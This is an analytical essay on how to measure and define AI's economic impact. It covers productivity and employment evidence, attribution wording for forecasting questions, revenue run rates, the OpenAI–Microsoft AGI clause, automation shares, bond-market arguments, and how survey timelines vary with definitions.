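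US worker productivity grew much faster in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6%. Mutikani reports in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that economists had expected 2.8%. But a revision had just raised the second quarter's figure from 1.4% to 2.1%, so exceeding the forecast by 0.8 points in one quarter means little.

Another approach is to estimate AI's effect from how much people use it. The share of American working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and a review of studies in real workplaces found average gains of 15–30%. Multiplying the 1.6-point rise by these gains gives about 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points, which roughly matches Mint's estimate that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 points to productivity growth over the year. The article calls that "almost certainly too generous" because it assumes that workers put all the time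 they save to good use. Even so, the estimate is far from zero, and an effect this size would be almost impossible to detect in national figures because revisions move them by several tenths of a point.

Industry data should make an effect easier to see, because AI use varies so much between industries. St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) compared output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, with the whole economy:

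| Period | Information sector | Whole economy | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% | 11.5 points | 6.3 |
| Average year, 2010–2026 | 7.68% | 1.22% | 6.5 points | 6.3 |

The difference in productivity growth between the two sectors nearly doubled, as one would expect if AI were helping the sector that uses it most. But growth rose by the same proportion in both, so a general improvement that scaled up every industry's usual growth would produce the same numbers. One year is also a short period to compare with a 16-year average.

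Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, but the trends in all three were fairly steady, with no clear break after ChatGPT's release. They suggest watching for a growing gap between the most and least exposed industries.

Some evidence suggests a link with AI use. Economists at the St. Louis Fed found that industries whose workers reported saving the most time with AI had also sped up the most compared with their own 2015–2019 trend, as Keynes explains. Comparing each industry with its own trend removes any lead it already had, but not other new influences, and workers may misjudge how much time they save.

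AI adoption can be correlated with productivity growth across industries and still explain little of the national total. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the change in each industry's contribution to the total. A few industries accounted for most of the gains.

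It may take hindsight to tell whether AI caused an economic change. The Swedish business site Realtid reports in *AI ökar tempot* that researchers at the San Francisco Fed compared the present with the mid-1990s and thought the United States might be in the early stages of an AI-driven boom that would become clear only later.

### Young workers and the choice of comparison group

Employment records allow finer comparisons because they cover individual workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records for millions of American workers to compare employment in the occupations most and least exposed to AI, separately for each age group. It also compares jobs within the same firm in the same month, so if a firm lost a big customer and cut staff by 10% across all jobs, that would not count as an effect of AI.

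They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, relative to the least exposed. There was no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

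The 19% gap compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19% of their jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and 10 who would have become programmers become nurses instead. Employment is now 90 in exposed jobs and 110 in the others, a gap of 18%, but all 200 people are still working. An impact definition based on jobs lost requires measuring the total change in employment.

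The gap could also have another cause. Brookings points out that exposed jobs differ from other jobs in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can do them from home, and how much tariffs and immigration affect them. Lambert and Schindler offer remote work as an explanation, which is plausible because beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar pattern when they left out jobs that people can do remotely, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation.

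*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no such effect in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after the tools appeared. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

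The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Danish study mostly measures what happened to people who already had jobs, while slower hiring hurts people still looking for work. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI has affected young workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs. The Danish data also end before AI agents could do long tasks on their own.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What could still explain a difference |
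|---|---|---|
| Exposed and less exposed jobs in the same firm | Anything that affects the whole firm, such as falling sales | Anything that affects exposed jobs in particular, such as earlier over-hiring of programmers |
| Younger and older workers in the same occupation | A fall in demand for the occupation at every age | Anything that mainly affects beginners, such as remote training |
| Chatbot users and non-users, before and after | Lasting differences between the two groups | Ambitious workers may adopt AI just as their careers improve; effects on non-users are invisible |
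| An industry and its own earlier trend | Lasting differences between industries | Any other change that began at about the same time |

*What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, suggests that AI may be part of the reason new graduates have had a hard time finding work, but that its effect on total employment is probably small. Carollo and colleagues also found some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but small, mixed effects overall. There is fairly good evidence that something has reduced openings for young people in jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a leading explanation. The evidence that AI has reduced total employment is very weak.

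### What companies and trials can show

A company that announces layoffs and blames AI is a poor witness. It may really have lost sales or hired too many people in 2021, but "we are becoming more efficient with AI" sounds better to investors than "we made a mistake". Its managers may be cutting jobs because they expect AI to do the work next year, or because they need the money for data centres. Both are effects of AI in a sense, but neither shows that AI has replaced anyone. Managers also don't know how many people they would have employed without AI. (The bias can run the other way too, if a company fears bad publicity.)

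Claims about productivity have the same weakness. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although AI's effects are unclear in national data. Goldman Sachs collected such claims and found an average gain of 32%, but Keynes likens their value as evidence to that of parents' boasts at a playground. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of American executives and finds that measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived.

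Trials are much better evidence, because researchers can choose at random who gets the AI and use the people without it to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In one trial, ChatGPT reduced the time people took to finish writing tasks by nearly 40%. But if writing takes up a tenth of a worker's week, this saves nearly 4% of it, and the employer gains only if the worker does something useful with that time. Quality can also fall when people rely on AI for tasks it does badly, as Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee.

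A trial can correctly measure the gain for each person and still overstate the gain for the whole industry. Suppose half of a city's estate agents get an AI that writes better advertisements, and they sell 20% more houses than the other half. If the number of buyers hasn't changed, the agents with the AI have mostly taken sales from their competitors. Once every agent has the AI, total sales may hardly rise. Trials can also miss benefits, because they rarely last long enough for companies to reorganise or for new companies to appear.

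### Putting the cause into a forecasting question

A question writer can handle attribution in three ways: leave the cause out, require that AI be the cause, or let a named organisation decide. To compare them, suppose a country's output falls from 100 to 90 in a one-year recession and then grows by 12% to 100.8, with no contribution from AI. The growth threshold is Nadella's 10%.

| Wording | Ruling on the recovery | Main weakness |
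|---|---|---|
| "Growth exceeds 10%" | Yes, wrongly | Any cause will do |
| "Growth exceeds 10% because of AI" | Should be no | No agreed way to decide what the cause was |
| "A named body finds that AI caused growth above 10%" | Almost certainly no | The body may never rule, or may rule years later |

**"Growth exceeds 10%"** is easy to check, but growth can pass 10% for reasons other than AI. In the third quarter of 2020, American GDP grew at an annual rate of about 35%, faster than Cotra's 30%, as businesses reopened after the first pandemic shutdowns. Output was still below its pre-pandemic level. This criterion can also miss a real effect of AI. If AI adds four points to growth while a war subtracts four, growth stays the same.

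A better growth rule removes most false positives from recessions without mentioning AI. The writer can measure growth from the previous peak:

growth from peak = (current output / previous peak)^(1 / years since the peak) − 1

In the example, annual growth is (100.8 / 100)^(1/2) − 1, or about 0.4%, so the recovery no longer counts. This doesn't help with an oil discovery or a change in accounting rules, though either is less of a problem for world output than for a small country's.

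"Because of AI" excludes growth that comes entirely from a recovery, if everyone agrees on the facts. But suppose the economy grows 12%, with 9 points from the recovery and 3 from AI. Growth would have been below 10% without AI, yet AI supplied only a quarter of it. One judge could reasonably say that growth exceeded 10% because of AI and another could disagree, even though they agree on every number. The writer of the criterion needs to choose between "growth would have been below 10% without AI" and "AI accounted for most of the growth".

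The effect of one cause can also depend on another. Suppose AI alone would add one point to growth and new power stations alone would add one, but the two together add six because AI needs the electricity. Removing either one would then lower growth by five points. The two effects sum to ten, although growth rose by only six, so no single division of the credit is correct. Whoever writes the question also has to specify whether building data centres counts as an effect of AI. If it does, a construction boom could meet the question's criterion before AI had done much work.

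A definition can require a named body to find that AI caused the change. Whoever applies the definition then has to look for a document instead of settling an argument about economics, which is easier, but only if the definition specifies the body precisely. In October 2026, the St. Louis Fed's blog said early AI gains might be appearing in the information sector. Three weeks later, a staff paper by Carollo and colleagues found that the aggregate effects appeared to be small. The statements are compatible, but someone deciding whether "the Federal Reserve" had found that AI was raising productivity could have cited either. Both carried a notice that the views were not necessarily those of the Federal Reserve.

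The question therefore needs to name a type of publication, the finding it must contain, a deadline, and what happens if the body publishes nothing. The deadline should allow for slow research, since about five months passed between most of the analysis and the publication of the staff paper. The body may also have an interest in the answer. Mint reported that Kevin Warsh, while he was the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, was counting on an AI-driven productivity boom to help bring down inflation. With this wording, forecasters are partly predicting how cautious an institution will be, as well as what AI will do.

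A fourth option is to fix a calculation in advance. For example, forecasters could predict whether the gap in productivity growth between the industries that Soto and colleagues class as most and least exposed to AI will be at least three percentage points wider over the next three years than it was in 2015–2019. A national recovery that lifted both groups equally would not meet this threshold. However, a recovery concentrated in finance and software would meet it even if AI were not the cause, and a real AI effect that spread evenly across all industries would not. Still, anyone could repeat the calculation, and forecasters would know these weaknesses before making a prediction.

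An attribution clause matters more when the growth threshold is low. The United States has often grown by 3% a year without AI, so growth at that rate would not show AI's effect unless other causes could be ruled out. If world output grew by 30% a year for five years, measured from its previous peak, economists would still argue about AI's exact contribution, but no recovery, oil discovery or data revision could explain that growth.

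## Can revenue, automation share or interest rates serve as the test?

Economic growth responds late to AI, and its causes are hard to establish, so some forecasters prefer measures that should move earlier. Company revenue, the share of work that AI does and long-term interest rates all fall between a demonstration of what AI can do and national growth. They differ in how quickly they become available, how clear they are and how easy they are to manipulate.

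| Measure | When figures appear | Main ambiguity | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Every quarter, for listed companies | Which sales count | Pick a favourable month or accounting method |
| Profit | Every quarter, for listed companies | Which costs count, and over how many years | Spend more on computing to postpone a profit |
| Share of work automated | Whenever a company chooses to publish | The unit and the list of tasks | Have AI do extra work that nobody needs |
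| Long-term real interest rates | Every trading day | Whether AI or something else moved them | Very hard for an AI company, though governments and central banks affect them |

### The $100 billion profit test

For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for such a contract, especially since OpenAI might gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

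In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test. In the wording Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

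A convincing forecast might be enough to show "the ability to generate" profits, but a requirement for actual profits would be met only once the money came in. METR lists the test among definitions based on economic effects, which fits a requirement for actual profits. The companies did not publish the contract, so outsiders can't tell how a dispute would have ended.

Profit is a poor sign of what AI can do. If three companies sell AI that can do all office work, competition may leave none of them with much profit. A company with a modest chatbot and a large advertising business could eventually make $100 billion in profit. Profits also arrive late. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027 but also expects to use up $40 billion in cash that year, so it could pass a test of $100 billion in revenue while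 still losing money.

The companies revised the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel verified AGI.

That arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published in April, the payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison sensibly concluded that the AGI clause was dead, since neither the payments nor the licence now seems to depend on AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake, replaced tests based on a profit threshold and a panel of experts with fixed dates.

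### Run rates and booked revenue

Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion a year on 31 October 2026, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The figures come from the prospectus for its stock-market listing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months. This figure is less certain because it comes from the Wall Street Journal's sources, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), rather than from a public filing.

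A run rate is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, while booked revenue is what a company earned over a completed period. Anthropic booked $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is $68 billion a year, slightly below the run rate at the end of the quarter.

The gap is wider over a full year. OpenAI began 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion but had booked about $13 billion in 2025, according to a leaked statement cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If a company's revenue doubles every year, its run rate passes any threshold nearly six months before its revenue for the previous 12 months does.

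Reported run rates can also be wrong. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion. Someone ruling on whether OpenAI had reached $60 billion could have answered yes in September and no in October.

There are two explanations for the mistake. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), it came from an attempt to make the figure comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI does not, and Anthropic pays those companies about 16% of the money. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors started from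 $40 billion in August and added the 70% growth OpenAI later told them about, which gives $68 billion. Both explanations may be partly true.

Fraud is a smaller concern. Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic announced its run rates while raising money, so false figures would have been securities fraud. But honest figures can include sales that a question writer would want to exclude. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI developers who train their models on Claude's answers.

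Revenue can also grow more slowly than use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. If models do more work for less money, a revenue test will miss some of the change.

### Why AI sales barely show up in GDP

The two companies' latest run rates add up to $131 billion, or about 0.4% of US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion. Even this overstates their share of the economy, because GDP measures value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies.

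Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output. Gross output, like revenue, includes the value of everything a company buys from others. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If it bought all of that from other companies, its own value added was at most about $7 billion, or 42% of its revenue. Much of the rest is value added by cloud and chip companies, some of them abroad.

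Growth depends on how much sales rise. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate in July was $65 billion, seven times its level at the end of 2025, so it started the year at about $9 billion. OpenAI started at $20 billion. Their combined run rate was therefore about $29 billion at the start of 2026 and has since risen by about $102 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. The contribution to growth must be smaller, since some customers are foreign and many are businesses that use AI to make something else.

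Now suppose that the combined $131 billion grows by 50% a year for five years. It reaches almost $1 trillion. Even if every extra dollar were new American output, the increase would average about 0.6% of today's GDP a year. AI could become one of the largest industries in the country while growth stayed within its historical range. (This covers only sales. AI's effect on its customers' productivity could be much larger.)

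### Revenue as a forecasting anchor

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses revenue as one anchor for its forecasts, meaning a measurable quantity from which it extrapolates. The group estimates what AI companies would earn once their systems could do a large part of human work, then works out when revenue would reach that sum if the current trend continued.

Revenue is an attractive test because it depends on ability, reliability, price and adoption at once. A customer who keeps paying for a model has probably found it useful, which a benchmark score cannot show.

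When AI revenue would reach the target depends heavily on the target and the growth rate. Davidson associated AI able to do 20% of cognitive work with $10 trillion a year, which is 76 times the combined run rate of $131 billion. That run rate grew about 4.5-fold in roughly ten months in 2026, and at this pace it would reach $10 trillion in the first half of 2029. If it only doubled each year, it would get there in early 2033. But competition might leave AI companies with only a tenth of the value they create. The target would then be $1 trillion, and annual doubling would reach it before the end of 2029.

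There is little reason to expect the 2026 pace to continue. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and OpenAI's run rate then stopped growing for two months. Revenue of $131 billion is also only about 0.1% of world output, so growth at that size is weak evidence of what customers would do if AI sales approached a tenth of world output.

### Mann's test of hiring

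Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a test based on hiring. An employer hires an AI agent for a job for one to three months and learns only afterwards that the worker was a machine. If the employer would have been satisfied with a person who did the same work, the AI passes for that job. According to the summary *Economic Turing Test*, transformative AI has arrived when AI passes for 50% of jobs, weighted by pay.

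This is a capability definition, because the AI can pass a set of trials even if no employer keeps it on. The test is harder than most benchmarks, since a month in a job includes unclear instructions, changing priorities and colleagues who don't reply. It is also expensive to run. Mann suggested testing a representative basket of jobs, like the basket of goods statisticians use to compare prices.

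Weighting by pay can make "half" misleading. In an economy where 20 people earn $150,000 and 80 earn $35,000, an AI that passed the test for all of the well-paid jobs and none of the others would cover 52% of pay but only 20% of workers. Critics object that this weighting favours office work, where AI has advanced fastest, and that the 50% threshold is arbitrary. The weighting is reasonable for estimating economic value, but less so for estimating how many people might lose their jobs.

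The test also treats each job as a whole. An AI that could do 95% of every job would score zero if the last 5% always revealed that it was an AI. Such an AI could still change the economy enormously, because employers could divide the work differently. Mann also mentioned world GDP growth above 10% as a sign of transformative AI, but the two signs could appear many years apart.

### What the laboratories' automation figures count

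AI companies publish automation figures for their own work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. By September the figure was more than 90%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work.

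The gap between 90% and 26% is not a contradiction, because writing code is only one part of research. An invented software team illustrates how much the unit matters. Before AI, its weekly work looked like this:

| Work | Tasks | Lines of code | Hours | Hourly pay | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing features | 6 | 9,000 | 30 | $50 | $1,500 |
| Testing | 3 | 1,000 | 30 | $60 | $1,800 |
| Design and planning | 1 | 0 | 40 | $120 | $4,800 |

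AI then takes over only writing features. It now does 90% of the team's work measured by lines of code, 60% by tasks, 30% by hours and 19% by wages.

The list of tasks matters as much as the unit. Suppose the team spends the 30 hours saved on new work, such as checking the AI's code. On the original list, AI still does 30 of the 100 hours of work. If the list includes the new work, AI does 30 of 130 hours, or 23%, although it does the same work as before. If the list includes only the tasks that people do now, AI's share is zero.

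A moving list can also inflate the share. If the team has AI run extra tests that would have taken a person 300 hours, AI's share rises to 330 of 430 hours, or 77%. Nobody would have paid a person to run most of those tests. A fixed list such as Davidson's prevents this, though it leaves out new kinds of work.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the amount of code written is a bad measure of effort. Mint reports that Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of that, the other 10% would be 4.5 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing that much more code by themselves, so the two figures probably count different things.

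The 26% figure is meant to measure something more important, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model might misjudge who led a project, and outsiders can't check the ratings without access to internal records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing highly automated. An independent rater who used the same rules every six months would produce a much better test, at least of AI research, which is a tiny part of the economy.

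### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Interest rates reflect what investors expect as well as what has already happened. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, argues that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) should rise long before transformative AI arrives.

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If most people expect this, lenders become scarce and borrowers plentiful, so the real rate has to rise. The standard equation is:

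r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting. The parameter θ describes how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. Now suppose everyone becomes certain that growth will be 2% for ten years and 10% for the following 20. Average growth over the 30 years is 7.3%, so the real rate on a 30-year bond rises to 8.3% ten years before growth changes.

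Expecting disaster also raises interest rates, because people who think they may not live to spend their savings save less. A 1% annual risk of human extinction would add about one percentage point to the interest rate. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either abundance or catastrophe.

Halperin, Chow and Mazlish also found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Since real rates were low when they wrote, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

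That conclusion is strong only against near-certainty. Suppose investors give the fast-growth path above a 20% chance and otherwise expect 2% growth. A bond's price depends on how much people would value its payment in each case:

price of $1 in 30 years = 0.8 × e^(−0.03 × 30) + 0.2 × e^(−0.083 × 30) = about $0.34

This price implies a real rate of about 3.6%, only 0.6 percentage points above the rate with no chance of fast growth. The slow-growth case has the most influence on the price because people value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide a rise of this size.

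### What the bond market has done

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the argument in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by studying US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. The declines were largest for long-term bonds and also appeared in inflation-protected bonds.

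In the simple model that Andrews and Farboodi used, such a fall means that investors lowered their forecasts for consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance less likely. Neither means that investors had dismissed transformative AI. If a slightly disappointing release led them to lower its probability from 10% to 8%, yields would fall. There were also few major releases in two years, and other economic news affected bonds in the same weeks.

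The equation also assumes that the people who set bond prices will share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down even if they expected the economy to grow quickly. If a few shareholders received most of the gains, the average growth rate would poorly predict how much everyone else saved.

Investors may also be wrong. Anyone who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet may lose money for years before it pays. Someone who expects extinction has even less reason to bet, since they don't expect to live to spend the profit.

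Interest rates can also rise without any transformation. Nolan reports that Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing. If AI companies and their suppliers borrow heavily to build data centres, they could push real rates up even if the AI disappoints. A question about whether the yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds will exceed 5% would be easy to resolve and hard to manipulate, but a yes would not show that transformative AI had arrived, or even that investors expected it.

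## How many years apart can the definitions resolve?

Published forecasts for advanced AI run from 2028 to 2098. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about the technology, but much of it comes from how the question is worded. The clearest evidence is from AI Impacts, which asked randomly chosen groups of AI researchers two nearly identical questions and got answers several decades apart.

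### Two questions about almost the same thing

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Some answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and others answered one about "full automation of labor":

- HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
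- Full automation arrives when, for any occupation, machines "could be built to carry out the task", again better and more cheaply than people.

Grace and colleagues included the same instruction in both questions: "Think feasibility, not adoption". They also asked people to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

Both are therefore capability definitions with a condition on price. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Full automation is, if anything, slightly easier to reach, because it only requires that the machines could be built. Yet researchers expected full automation much later than machines that can do every task.

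| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results are based on replies from 1,580 researchers, about 10% of those invited. The sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

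### Expected delay or question wording?

It is tempting to read the 69 years as the time that researchers expect employers to take to adopt AI. But if respondents followed the instructions, the gap includes no time for adoption at all. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it, and they suggest several possibilities:

- Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Picturing difficult cases may have pushed their dates back.
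- Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have ignored the instruction and allowed time for adoption.

Only the last of these is expected delay. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, differences between the two groups of respondents are very unlikely to explain a gap this large. But the questions differed in several ways at once, so the survey can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

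Other surveys give some support to the idea that people are more cautious when they think about particular jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. Both questions are about ability, so adoption can't explain the difference. One explanation is that people know the awkward parts of their own jobs. Another is that AI has to succeed only once to make a discovery but must be reliable to do a job.

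The size of the gap also depends on the probability chosen. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years. The gap at 50% is much wider, partly because of how AI Impacts combines the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. It enters an answer of "never" as 100 million years. Suppose 30% of respondents are sure that full automation will never happen. The other 70% then have to give it an average probability of about 71% before the combined figure reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

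Even the format of the answer can change the forecast. Half the respondents in 2023 gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. Answers in the first format put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away, although the definition was the same.

The gap is therefore weak evidence about diffusion lag and much better evidence that people's estimated dates for distant events are unstable. It almost halved between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, and a real economic delay would be unlikely to shrink that much so quickly.

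The capability dates are unreliable too. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. Alpöge released his proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. He steered the work, so the proof may not strictly count as AI's, but an error of more than 20 years is hard to dismiss. It is weaker evidence about when machines could replace surgeons or salespeople.

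### Forecasts that use other definitions

In July 2026, the central forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Both are forecasts of when an AI will pass a set of capability tests. The tests for the "first general AI system" are harder and include robotics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast for AGI's arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

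Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An even chance within that 80% is only a 40% chance overall, so the experts' unconditional date would be later than 2050. (This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for what it also calls HLMI, but it defines the term as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. This definition doesn't require the AI to do physical work or meet any condition on price. The group also forecasts an "automated coder", a much narrower milestone that covers only programming.

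| Forecast | When people made it | What AI must be able to do | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | July 2026 | Pass a set of tests | 2028 |
| HLMI, AI Futures Project | 2025 | Every cognitive task better than people | 2030 |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | July 2026 | Pass a harder set of tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
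| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Full automation, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

None of these definitions requires anyone to use the AI, so the whole 70-year range lies within capability definitions. Forecasts of economic impact are separate. Moll and Imas, for example, think growth above 10% in advanced economies is extremely unlikely before the late 2030s.

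The forecasts are for different events, so averaging the dates would make no sense. The average of 2028 and 2098 is 2063, which is not a forecast for either event.

The definitions alone can't explain the differences between the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' HLMI in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and price, yet its date is eight years later. The AI Futures Project's definition is fairly similar to the institute's, but its date is 20 years earlier. The groups evidently also disagree about the technology.

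Forecasters who predict one kind of milestone well may not predict another well. The AI Futures Project found that its participants' forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but too low on revenue growth.

### One future with six dates

An invented future makes it possible to compare definitions without any disagreement about the facts. Suppose that four rules describe the world economy, with all work weighted by its pay:

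1. AI can do 50% of paid work better than people in 2029. It gains 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 90% in 2033, and never learns to do the rest.
2. Each task becomes as cheap for AI as for a person two years after AI can first do it.
3. Employers hand the task over eight years after that.
4. World output grows by 3% divided by the share of work that people still do.

The growth rule is only a convenient calculation. When AI does 70% of the work, people do the other 30%, and output grows by 3% ÷ 0.3, or 10%.

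| Year | Work AI can do | Work AI can do at human cost or less | Work AI does | World growth | Definition first met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 3% | |
| 2030 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 3% | OpenAI's charter: AI outperforms people at most valuable work |
| 2031 | 70% | 50% | 0% | 3% | |
| 2032 | 80% | 60% | 0% | 3% | Karnofsky's test about jobs: over half of wages, at roughly human cost |
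| 2033 | 90% | 70% | 0% | 3% | |
| 2034 | 90% | 80% | 0% | 3% | |
| 2035 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 3.3% | Cotra: growth would be 30% if people used AI wherever it paid |
| 2036 | 90% | 90% | 20% | 3.8% | |
| 2037 | 90% | 90% | 30% | 4.3% | |
| 2038 | 90% | 90% | 40% | 5% | |
| 2039 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 6% | |
| 2040 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 7.5% | AI does more than half of all work |
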